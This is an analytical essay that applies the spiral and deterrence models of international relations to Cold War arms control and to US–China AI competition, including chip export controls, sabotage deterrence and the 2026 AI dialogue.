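The internal change may have had foreign causes. Jack Matlock, Reagan's ambassador in Moscow, argued that contact with Reagan convinced Gorbachev that he could build trust with the United States. According to a review of his book in The New York Review of Books, Matlock thought Gorbachev also came to see that Soviet aggression and militarism had helped cause the hostility. In Jervis's terms, Gorbachev stopped making the mistake that drives a spiral. The two leaders met largely to discuss nuclear weapons, and at Reykjavik in 1986 they nearly agreed to abolish them all. If Matlock is right, arms talks helped reduce hostility even when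 they produced no limits.

Fear of nuclear war may also have contributed. In *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, Zubok accepts that this fear gave the new Soviet leaders an important reason to disarm, but thinks Gorbachev's reform programme, ideas and personality mattered at least as much.

Economic decline could also explain both the arms cuts and the political change. In *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, Trachtenberg (2014) asks whether considerations of power shaped the last phase of the Cold War more than ideas did. If a failing economy would have forced any Soviet leader to retreat, the cuts are weaker evidence of Gorbachev's intentions, and the West was wrong to treat them as proof of peaceful aims. But decline can lead to different responses. Pipes thought it might lead to aggression abroad, and Brezhnev's immediate successors did not make comparable concessions.

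Historians of the "revisionist" school, who hold the United States mainly responsible for the Cold War, argue that it did not reciprocate Soviet concessions. In their view, as Jervis reports it, Washington kept demanding more until the Soviet bloc and then the Soviet Union dissolved. The deterrence model predicts this when a state makes concessions to an ambitious rival, which in the revisionist account is the United States. The revisionists may exaggerate, since the United States gave up missiles of its own and the Soviet Union had serious internal problems. But American hostility towards the Soviet Union fell while American demands rose, so each model correctly predicted part of the American response.

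## Which model fits US–China competition in AI

American and Soviet officials disagreed about why the other side wanted missiles, but they agreed that missiles were weapons. It is harder to tell when the United States or China is arming with AI, because the same technology can write software, run a factory or guide a drone. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole because AI is a general-purpose technology, not a specific weapon. Still, some parts of the competition are close enough to arming for the spiral and deterrence models to apply.

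### What counts as arming

Computing power, or "compute", is the closest equivalent to an arsenal. It comes from specialised chips and limits what a developer can train and run. American and allied companies make the best chips. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, cites an estimate that China's Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much compute as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026.

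The lead in frontier models, the most capable AI systems, is much smaller. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June 2026 David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, put it at six to nine months.

Both armed forces are also adopting AI. In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026), Qi Haotian of Peking University writes that they use it to process intelligence, run unmanned systems and shorten the time between finding a target and firing at it. Anthropic reports that the Chinese army has bought models from DeepSeek to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

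Export controls, which stop a rival from buying chips or the machines that make them, can create a security dilemma even though they are not weapons. Restraint in AI could therefore mean training frontier models more slowly, limiting military uses or relaxing export controls.

### Whether attack looks different from defence

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that could find weaknesses in software without human help. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker could have used the same ability to break in. Anthropic released the model for defence, but a Chinese cybersecurity analyst compared it to a rival that "has suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun".

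In *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) argues that how threatening a country's technology looks depends partly on its political economy. If a government can direct private companies, or if civilian and military industries share their work, foreigners cannot assume that a chip sold to a civilian company will stay in civilian use. Kot applies this to China, but American AI companies also sell to the US military, so Chinese observers have a similar problem.

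In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe conclude that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian systems are so alike that inspectors would have to examine a country's military and economic secrets to check that it was obeying a limit. They propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel and require military systems to differ visibly from civilian ones, for example through special hardware or watermarks.

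In Jervis's table of four worlds, this would move AI out of the row where observers cannot tell offensive forces from defensive ones. It is less clear whether attack has the advantage. Some analysts expect AI to help attackers, for example by making it easier to design new biological weapons, but the Firefox case shows that it can also help defenders.

### How much the leader would gain

The strongest claims about the advantage of being first concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at nearly all mental work, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this advantage in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to compress decades of military research into a few years, so a lead of a year or two could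 be as decisive as the coalition's technological lead of 20 to 30 years in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground campaign and lost 292 people. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of a year or two in superintelligence would probably be enough to disarm a nuclear power.

But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and James Fearon, another contributor to the collection, doubts that AI could overcome a nuclear arsenal. An attacker would have to destroy or block almost every warhead on the first attempt, without having tested the attack realistically. The defender could use decoys, move its forces unpredictably and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, adds that Chinese developers are so close behind American ones that the United States might not keep a monopoly for long.

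The size of the advantage matters because it can make a security seeker behave like an expansionist state. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to assume, shown in the first column of figures below. With these payoffs, a state does best by racing alone, so it races whatever the other side does. Kydd's theory of reassurance gives this order of preferences only to expansionist states, but here a security seeker would share it out of fear. Observers could then learn nothing about a state's aims from its racing.

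Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs leave out much of the danger. Hurried developers might lose control of a very capable system, which could harm every country. The other columns add an invented penalty for both sides if either one races.

| | No shared cost | Shared cost of 2 | Shared cost of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The state races alone | 4 | 2 | 0 |
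| Both race | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| The other side races alone | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Chance of the other side holding back that makes restraint the better choice | None is high enough | Above 0.67 | Above 0.4 |

With a shared cost of 2, each side would rather hold back if the other does, but both will still race if each thinks the other has a 0.5 chance of holding back. Another Lowy Institute article calls this the "suicide region", where both governments know the technology is unsafe but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. It concludes that the rational response is to ignore the risk. In the example, though, the rational response depends on how large the risk is. With a shared cost of 2, racing is the better choice once the chance that the rival will race exceeds about a third, but with a shared cost of 4 that chance has to exceed 0.6. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no government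 can be certain its rival will race, and that its own racing makes the rival more likely to do so.

### Whether either side can see restraint

A government that limited its AI development would want its rival to know. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI capability like planes or missiles, and that tests of it are imprecise. Large data centres are easier to find, but Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build dangerous systems on widely available hardware. Inspectors may then be unable to check limits that they can check now.

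Spying might help China see whether the United States is holding back. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy expects China to follow technical work inside American AI companies because their security is too weak to prevent it. Aschenbrenner wanted the companies to lock down their secrets so that China could not steal the American lead. Tighter security would also make it harder for China to detect American restraint.

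### What private companies change

Jervis's models describe governments that choose their own weapons. In the United States, private companies make many important decisions about AI. A rival may overestimate how coordinated these companies are, as Van Evera warned, and mistake a company's product for part of a national plan.

Companies also influence how governments see their rivals. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes American technology firms citing China when they oppose regulation or seek government money. In 2017, OpenAI's Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

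Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, calls export controls misguided, while Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, wants them tightened. Neither is a disinterested source on Chinese intentions, although either may be right.

### The spiral reading

Jinghan Zeng's *ChatGPT as a security threat* (2025) gives the clearest sequence of action and reaction. It argues that OpenAI's chatbot made Chinese leaders fear both falling behind and losing control of political information at home, so they regulated such systems while promoting China's own. DeepSeek's success then alarmed the United States and intensified the competition. *A Reshaped World?*, a Chinese article from Huaqiao University translated by CSIS, likewise treated the stakes as high, arguing that leadership in AI would help determine the future distribution of power.

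Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University applies Herz's idea in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (2025). Xiao writes that China's industrial plans made American officials fear that their country would lose its lead, and that Washington then restricted technology and investment. China saw these measures as an attempt to contain it and deny its right to develop. Xiao recommends that the two governments agree on which areas are too sensitive for cooperation, stop expanding them, and work together on less sensitive matters such as AI safety. But Xiao says little about what China's own armed forces want from AI, which is one of Washington's worries.

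Other critics doubt that China is in the race that Americans describe. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that most influential Chinese policy advisers did not expect AGI soon, and that Beijing's priority was to spread AI through the economy. Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". If he is right, Americans are misreading China's aims, which is closer to Van Evera's spirals of misperception than to his tragic spirals. The race could still become real if American efforts to win convinced China that it had to compete.

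The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened by describing a race for "global dominance". According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai that month said the plan had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. One remark is weak evidence that American pressure undermines supporters of AI safety in China, but it matches Garthoff's account of the Cold War, in which American pressure helped the Soviet officials least interested in compromise.

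### The deterrence reading

Aschenbrenner inferred the Chinese Communist Party's likely conduct abroad from its conduct at home, citing mass surveillance, the detention of Uyghurs and the suppression of Hong Kong. He also cited its threats against Taiwan. He admitted he did not know the party's intentions, but thought it too dangerous to assume they were good. He argued that only a "healthy lead" would let democracies slow down for safety when necessary, and that the United States could use that lead to impose safety rules on other countries.

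The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in 2024 that the government start a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. More recently, Anthropic argued for an American lead over China of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It describes the Chinese Communist Party as determined to make China the leading AI power and says the party already uses AI for censorship, repression and hacking. Anthropic also thinks safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large.

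These authors share the deterrence model's view of the rival, but some of their reasoning comes from the spiral model. Aschenbrenner expected China to make an extraordinary effort out of fear, once it saw from American progress what falling behind would mean. He rejected treaties because both governments would be tempted to break them, and that temptation would exist even if both wanted only safety. His case for an American lead therefore does not depend on Beijing being expansionist, although it is stronger if Beijing is.

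Rendall and colleagues doubt that an American lead would work as hoped. China might attack before the United States reached superintelligence, and an American government might not use its lead to improve safety. The effort to stay ahead could also shorten the lead by making China try harder.

### Chip controls in both models

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced computing chips and the equipment to make them. The Commerce Department said that China's armed forces had used supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, denied that Washington wanted to separate the two economies. Since the 1990s, the United States had generally allowed technology exports to civilian buyers and refused those that would directly help the military. Kot argues that officials stopped applying this policy to advanced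 chips because Xi Jinping's policies had made civilian and military buyers too hard to tell apart.

On this account, the controls began as a response to a security dilemma. A spiral theorist would expect China to see them as an attack on its whole economy, and many foreign observers saw them that way too. China's suspicion had some basis. According to Transformer, Axios reporters who interviewed senior Biden officials later wrote that the administration's overriding aim had been to stop China from getting ahead in AI. An official could sincerely want both to hinder the Chinese army and to keep China behind in AI.

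China's response also fits the spiral model. Huawei developed its Ascend 910C chip, which a University of Technology Sydney commentary (2025) described as a home-grown alternative to American products. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which tighter controls drive China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan.

But Anthropic notes that Beijing began its main programmes for chip independence years before the controls. Under the deterrence model, this suggests that China would have pursued independence anyway, and that the controls only made it slower and more expensive. Anthropic also cites Chinese executives who call the shortage of compute a main obstacle. The controls could have both slowed China's AI developers and strengthened China's determination to replace American chips, so evidence for one effect does not disprove the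 other.

In 2025 the Trump administration partly reversed course by letting Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a less powerful chip made for the Chinese market (Phenomenal World, *Great Power Antinomies*, 2025). If this was restraint, the spiral model predicts that China would feel safer, while the deterrence model predicts that it might demand more. Instead, China summoned Nvidia over suspicions about its chips, which the company denied. UTS (2025) took this as a sign that Beijing would push harder for self-sufficiency while improving its bargaining position.

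The episode is a poor test of either model, because the sale was a weak signal of good intentions. Nvidia profited from it, and Sacks, then at the White House, argued that Chinese AI should run on American chips so that China had less reason to build its own. A United States that wanted to dominate China could have made the same sale, so Chinese officials had reason to treat it as an attempt to keep China dependent on American chips.

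### What is known about each side's aims

Each camp chooses evidence that supports its picture of the rival, and much of that evidence would look similar whichever picture was right.

| Evidence | What people infer from it | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| China's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for AI in the economy, does not mention AGI. | China is not racing. | Weak on military aims, which an economic plan could leave out. |
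| Beijing has not brought the country's compute together for one large project. | China is not racing. | Stronger, because such a project would be hard to hide. But a shortage of chips could also explain it. |
| China's army is buying AI for drones and cyber operations. | China wants to overturn the balance of power. | Weak, because a security seeker would buy these too, as the United States does. |
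| The Communist Party uses AI for repression at home. | China would use a lead to dominate others. | Strong on how it governs, indirect on what it wants abroad. |
| China threatens Taiwan. | China is expansionist. | Strong on Taiwan itself. Beijing regards the island as its own, so this reveals less about further aims. |
| American plans speak of dominance. | The United States wants to hold China down. | Moderate. Washington has also allowed some chip sales. |

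The evidence that China is not racing to AGI also goes out of date quickly. China's five-year plan of March 2026 promises to "explore development paths" towards general AI. Transformer reads this as cautious, but it goes further than the AI+ Initiative did. Even good evidence that China is not racing would not settle whether it is a security seeker, since an expansionist state might also choose not to race if it doubted that AGI was near.

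### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, took out a newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the "AI War". Two months later he, Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt published *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which argued against seeking a monopoly on superintelligence. They expected that if a state saw its rival approaching superintelligence, it would sabotage the rival's project by cyberattack or, if necessary, by striking its data centres. If every government knew this, none would try to build superintelligence alone. They called the arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and said they were describing a form of deterrence, not calling for attacks.

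Delaney tested the idea on a case in which the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. He estimated a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he thought there was a 60 per cent chance that China would use sabotage to delay American development by at least six months. If it did, he estimated a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three would happen.

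A person who accepts the deterrence model would welcome an American threat to sabotage a Chinese bid, but would dislike mutual threats of sabotage because they allow China to remove the lead that is supposed to keep democracies safe. If the United States gave way, China might also conclude that threats work. Such a person would prefer underground data centres and a promise of severe retaliation, both of which Delaney lists as policies for those who favour an American race.

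The spiral model's implications are more mixed. If both sides accept that neither can get far ahead, the arrangement resembles the nuclear balance after the mid-1960s, when Jervis thought mutual security became possible. But the threat could easily frighten a state that believed its work was peaceful. The two sides have not agreed on when an AI project becomes intolerable, and a government could mistake an ordinary power failure for an attack. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model suggests how long the resulting mistrust could last.

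Timing also makes sabotage less stable than nuclear deterrence. A state with protected missiles can wait to retaliate until after an attack, but a saboteur has to act before its rival succeeds. A government unsure how close its rival is may therefore feel pressure to strike early. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war over apparently harmless computing, but they think either might risk one if the other's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

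Reassurance could reduce that pressure, but Delaney argues that nobody could make the United States keep its earlier promises once it had gained a decisive advantage. He suggests that it could train its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build replacements without this rule. This would be a costly signal, because a state that wanted to dominate others would not willingly give up the means to do so. Delaney doubts that the United States would restrict itself that much.

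### When each side thinks safety requires the lead

Qi thinks "security dilemma" is an insufficient description of the military competition, because both countries hope to use AI to change the status quo in their own favour. If they want this advantage for its own sake, they resemble Glaser's insecure expansionist states. If they want it because they would not feel safe without it, they are in what Jervis called a deep security dilemma.

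Anthropic's target shows how such a dilemma could arise. Suppose the United States feels safe only if it is at least 12 months ahead, while China feels safe only if it is no more than 6 months behind. No gap would satisfy both, even if neither wants to attack. If China could tolerate being 15 months behind, any US lead of 12 to 15 months would satisfy both. The Chinese figures are hypothetical, and no public source establishes what gap Beijing would accept.

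Each side's requirements depend largely on what it believes superintelligence could do. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state can fall well behind in AI and still deter an invasion. Leaders who accepted his argument would still want the lead for wealth and influence, but could tolerate losing it. Many officials have not treated AI as decisive. China's main economic planning body has compared it to the steam engine and electricity, and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction.

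Aschenbrenner expected such doubts to disappear as AI improved. He thought that by the time both governments took the dangers seriously enough to want a treaty, they would also believe that a country that fell a few months behind might never catch up. This is Gray's arms control paradox applied to AI, and it has the same weakness, since governments might want a treaty while they could still accept one. Rendall and colleagues suggest joint research on AI safety, which might succeed even if limits fail. It would improve the chance that whoever built superintelligence first could control it, and neither government would have to give up the lead to take part.

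## The US–China AI talks of 2026 as a test

President Trump and President Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. They agreed to hold regular talks about it and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Trump's officials say they also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. A spiral theorist would hope that such agreements make each government less afraid of the other, while a deterrence theorist would expect them to change nothing important, or to give the more ambitious side time to get ahead.

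### From the trade truce to the Beijing summit

The improvement in relations began with trade. In early 2025 the two countries were in open confrontation over tariffs and technology. Trump and Xi met in South Korea that autumn. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), China agreed to "effectively eliminate" its export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics and weapons, and to stop retaliating against American chipmakers. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), the sociologist Junmin Wang describes a smaller concession, saying that China only suspended the controls, until November 2026. Another contributor, the analyst Paul Triolo, adds that each side had pledged to avoid steps the other would see as a major escalation.

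Under the spiral model, a truce like this should reduce fear and lead to more cooperation. Under the deterrence model, an ambitious state would use the pause to make itself less vulnerable and then press harder. Over the next six months the two governments cooperated more, while China went on building a chip industry that would free it from American suppliers. A state that only wanted security would want that independence too, so the truce did not show which model was right.

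Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the leaders agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Chinese statements use almost the same phrase, but Liu (2026) judged in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* that the two governments meant different things by it. Washington presented the summit as a set of deals, while Beijing presented it as a doctrine for the whole relationship.

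On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had also agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that officials had held one such meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, but that a second never took place after Trump returned to office. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the new talks would cover ways to keep powerful AI models away from "non-state actors" such as criminals and terrorists. The spiral model can account for this agreement, since two frightened governments have good reason to explain themselves to each other. The deterrence model can too, because even an expansionist government loses nothing by discussing terrorists.

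### Chips that China was slow to buy

The United States was also easing some restrictions on chip sales. During the May summit, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, or about 750,000 in all. The H200 is Nvidia's second-tier AI chip. This was closer to restraint than an agreement to talk was, because the United States was giving up some of its ability to hold China back. The spiral model predicts that China would feel less threatened and offer something in return. The deterrence model predicts that China would take the chips, see the approval as weakness and ask for better ones.

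Instead, Beijing held up the purchases, and in November Bessent was still describing "a paucity of orders". Fudan University blames the American conditions. Under rules issued in January 2026, the US government took a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which made Chinese officials worry about tampering. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes for DigiChina that Chinese AI companies wanted the computing power, while security officials feared dependence on American technology. Trump's explanation was that the Chinese "want to develop their own".

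Neither model predicted this well. Like the H20 sale of 2025, the offer was a weak signal of good intentions, so it was unlikely to reassure Beijing. China's reluctance is modest evidence against the view that it exploits every American concession. But a government preparing for a long contest might also refuse foreign chips to protect its own manufacturers.

### An accusation and a dialogue

On 8 September, about two weeks before Xi was due in Washington, three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The White House had made a similar accusation in a memo before the May summit, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

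A deterrence theorist would see distillation as proof that China talks about cooperation while taking whatever it can. A spiral theorist could point to Asia Times (2026), which reports that Chinese companies turned to distillation as Washington tightened its chip controls. The companies may also have done it because it was cheap, whatever their government wanted. The public accusation was a hostile step, and the spiral model would predict a hostile reply, but Xi's visit still went ahead.

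Before the visit, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September for a round of trade negotiations. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that Bessent told reporters the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has one sentence on AI and does not mention the proposal. Four days later, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry confirmed that the talks had included the first AI dialogue (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

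After Trump and Xi met on 24 September, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel and faster work on military crisis communications, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the announcement did not define an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

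Beijing's account of the meeting was more general. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) records Xi's view that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". A frightened government might say this sincerely, but a government might also say it to get its rival to lower its guard.

The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, but by early December there was no public report of one. The dialogue's only known product is the incident channel, and there is no public evidence that either side has used it.

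### Shenzhen and the new chip controls

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips. The new rules also covered chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

After the meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for superintelligence. He added that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, Trump spoke against strong regulation of the technology, while Xi called for it to remain under human control.

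Bessent described a more specific agreement the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that neither country should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The second version would leave out most of what armed forces do. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that, as of 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

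*President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), the Chinese account reproduced by the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, mentions neither guardrails nor a military agreement. In it, Xi says only that the two countries should prevent AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. That is compatible with what Bessent described, but someone who read only this account would not know that the leaders had reached any understanding about military decisions.

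The new chip controls were a clearer test than the guardrails, because they harmed China's interests. The spiral model predicts that China would become more hostile and retaliate, while the deterrence model predicts that it would hold back. In the following days it held back, at least in public. Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The two armed forces also held their annual maritime safety talks from 18 to 20 November, according to *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (Global Times, 2026).

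This slightly favours the deterrence model, but a few days is a short time to judge by. China was hosting a large international summit that week and had good reason to avoid a quarrel. The leaders have extended the trade truce only to 10 January 2027, and the two sides have not settled their dispute over rare earths, so Beijing could still reply by restricting exports of them.

### Which came first

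At first sight, political relations improved before the two sides agreed on anything about AI. The truce came in 2025, the friendly summit in May 2026 and the dialogue in September. Jervis saw the same order under Gorbachev, and Gray thought arms control always followed peace.

But the truce included a suspension of China's export controls on rare earths. If that counts as restraint, then restraint came before friendlier relations, as the spiral model predicts. The order of events therefore supports opposite conclusions, depending on whether one treats the truce as a political agreement or as arms control.

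Relations also improved less than the summits suggest. Axios reported that in the weeks around the May meeting, the State Department sanctioned three Chinese firms over satellite images that had helped Iran strike American forces. The Treasury sanctioned Chinese refineries for buying Iranian oil, and Beijing ordered companies not to comply. At the summit, Xi warned Trump that their disagreement over Taiwan could lead to conflict, according to The Standard's *Trump lauds biggest summit as Xi talks tackle trade Iran* (2026). The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded that strategic competition had not changed. The two sides have not settled their main disputes, so what Ng calls a "fragile rapprochement" is at most a détente, and only if it lasts.

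Mutual economic vulnerability may instead have caused both the truce and the friendlier meetings. By 2025 each country knew that the other could badly damage its economy, China by withholding rare earths and the United States by withholding chips. Triolo argues that such pressure had become futile because it hurt companies on both sides without giving either government lasting leverage. The two governments could have eased the pressure for that reason without thinking any better of each other.

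Apart from improved relations, the most likely cause of the AI talks is alarm about hacking. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) identify the turning point as 7 April, when Anthropic announced what its Mythos model could do. Lee reports that Chinese officials first suspected the Americans of exaggerating, then began to worry that American companies would keep such models to themselves while Chinese networks stayed exposed. This fear cannot explain the truce, which began about five months earlier, but it could have led to AI talks even if relations had not improved.

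The summits probably still affected the timing. The Geneva meeting of 2024 also followed a summit, and the dialogue lapsed when the American president changed. A shared danger gives officials something to discuss, but they meet only if their leaders approve the talks.

### Agreements that limit no capability

Neither country has agreed to train a smaller model, delay a release or give up a weapon, so the channel and the declarations are weak tests of restraint. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 0.5 chance that China is a security seeker. If a security seeker would accept an incident channel with probability 0.95 and an expansionist state with probability 0.9, China's acceptance raises the observer's estimate only to 0.51. A Chinese observer judging the United States would learn just as little.

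Keeping the promise about military decisions might require a greater sacrifice, but that depends on what the promise forbids. An officer would be "involved" whether he approved every target or released a swarm of drones and left the rest to software. If fighting became too fast for people to follow, keeping the promise would be a real sacrifice, but the other side would find it very hard to check whether it was being kept.

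MacCarthy and Schonander make a similar point about a 2024 declaration in which Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country's policy depended on the other's, and the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

The channel could still prevent a war between rivals who remain hostile, which is what Schelling wanted from emergency communications. A government whose power grid had failed could ask its rival whether the cause was a deliberate attack or an AI agent the rival had lost control of, but it would have to decide whether to believe the answer.

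### How much to ask of the talks

In July, before the dialogue had met, MacCarthy and Schonander wrote for the Brookings Institution that technical experts should use it to meet regularly and compare how they test models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons, rather than to seek limits. Each side would explain its methods, and neither would have to give anything up. Restrictions on releasing models might come later, once the two sides had restored some trust. Other specialists were more ambitious. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wanted an agreement that limited China's development of AI and, to a lesser extent, America's. Triolo hoped for a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines.

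MacCarthy and Schonander also wanted to keep export controls and China's use of open models off the agenda, because they feared Beijing would see pressure on these subjects as an attempt to hold it back in the name of safety. They also worried about who would attend. In Geneva the United States had sent technical experts and China had sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

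A government could accept this plan whether it believed the spiral model or the deterrence model, so accepting it would reveal little about that government's intentions. Regular meetings might still help each side's experts better understand what the other side fears.

Chinese officials want the talks to do more. On 28 September a foreign ministry spokesman called the dialogue "integral" to a stable relationship and described the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). A month later the foreign minister, Wang Yi, proposed that the two countries discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser,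 had already ruled out any move towards "global governance".

Some Chinese commentators expected little from the talks. Asia Times quotes the columnist Chen Xia, who predicted "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no American compromise on technology. Chen thought Trump was being friendly because of the congressional elections in November, and that Washington's policy of containing China would become more obvious afterwards. The talks have produced no limits, and the new chip controls came soon after the vote. But Trump also went to Shenzhen after the vote and praised Xi there, which an electoral motive does not explain. The controls may also have resulted partly from spying allegations connected with Nvidia, which had exposed disagreements within the administration over chips.

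Each country has interpreted the other's interest in talking as a sign of weakness. A commentary in Global Times attributed American behaviour to "panic" about Chinese models, while Bessent claimed that China wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead. Dulles explained Soviet restraint in much the same way. However, the commentary and Bessent's claim were both partly meant for audiences at home.

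Fudan University considers chips the most important and easily verified test of each side's sincerity. MacCarthy and Schonander would leave chips out of the talks. This would make it easier to keep experts meeting, but a successful dialogue might then not persuade Chinese observers that American aims had changed.

### Observations that would separate the models

Jervis advised people to say in advance what would change their minds. The next few years could provide several tests, and each applies to American aims as well as Chinese ones.

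| Event | If both sides mainly want security | If one side is expansionist | What could mislead an observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crisis over Taiwan | Both keep the incident channel open and use it to avoid mistakes. | The expansionist side closes it to add pressure, or uses it to deceive. | A frightened government may also close a channel in protest. |
| One side gives up something valuable without asking for payment | The other offers comparable restraint. | The other takes the benefit and demands more. | The other may not notice the restraint, or may suspect a trap. |
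| An AI accident that the other side has not detected | The government reports it, even though this reveals a weakness. | The government reports only what the other would have discovered anyway. | Both governments may keep the report secret. |

The Taiwan test would be more informative if the channel survived than if it closed. In August 2022 China cancelled meetings under the same maritime safety arrangement after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. Since Beijing regards the AI dialogue as part of the wider relationship, it might well suspend the dialogue too. Suppose the channel has a 0.3 probability of surviving a crisis if China is a security seeker and a 0.1 probability if it is expansionist. If the initial probability that China is a security seeker is 0.5, survival would raise it to 0.75, while closure would lower it only to 0.44.

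A good test of unilateral restraint would have to avoid the problems of the H200 sale. The United States might, for example, let Chinese companies rent computing power abroad for six months, with no fee and no inspection of their work. Using it would not alone count as exploitation, because a security seeker would use it too. The United States would learn more from whether Beijing then eased its controls on rare earths, stopped its companies from distilling American models, or just asked for better chips. China could test the United States by stopping distillation first. If Washington responded by tightening its controls further, the Chinese commentators who expect containment would have a stronger case.

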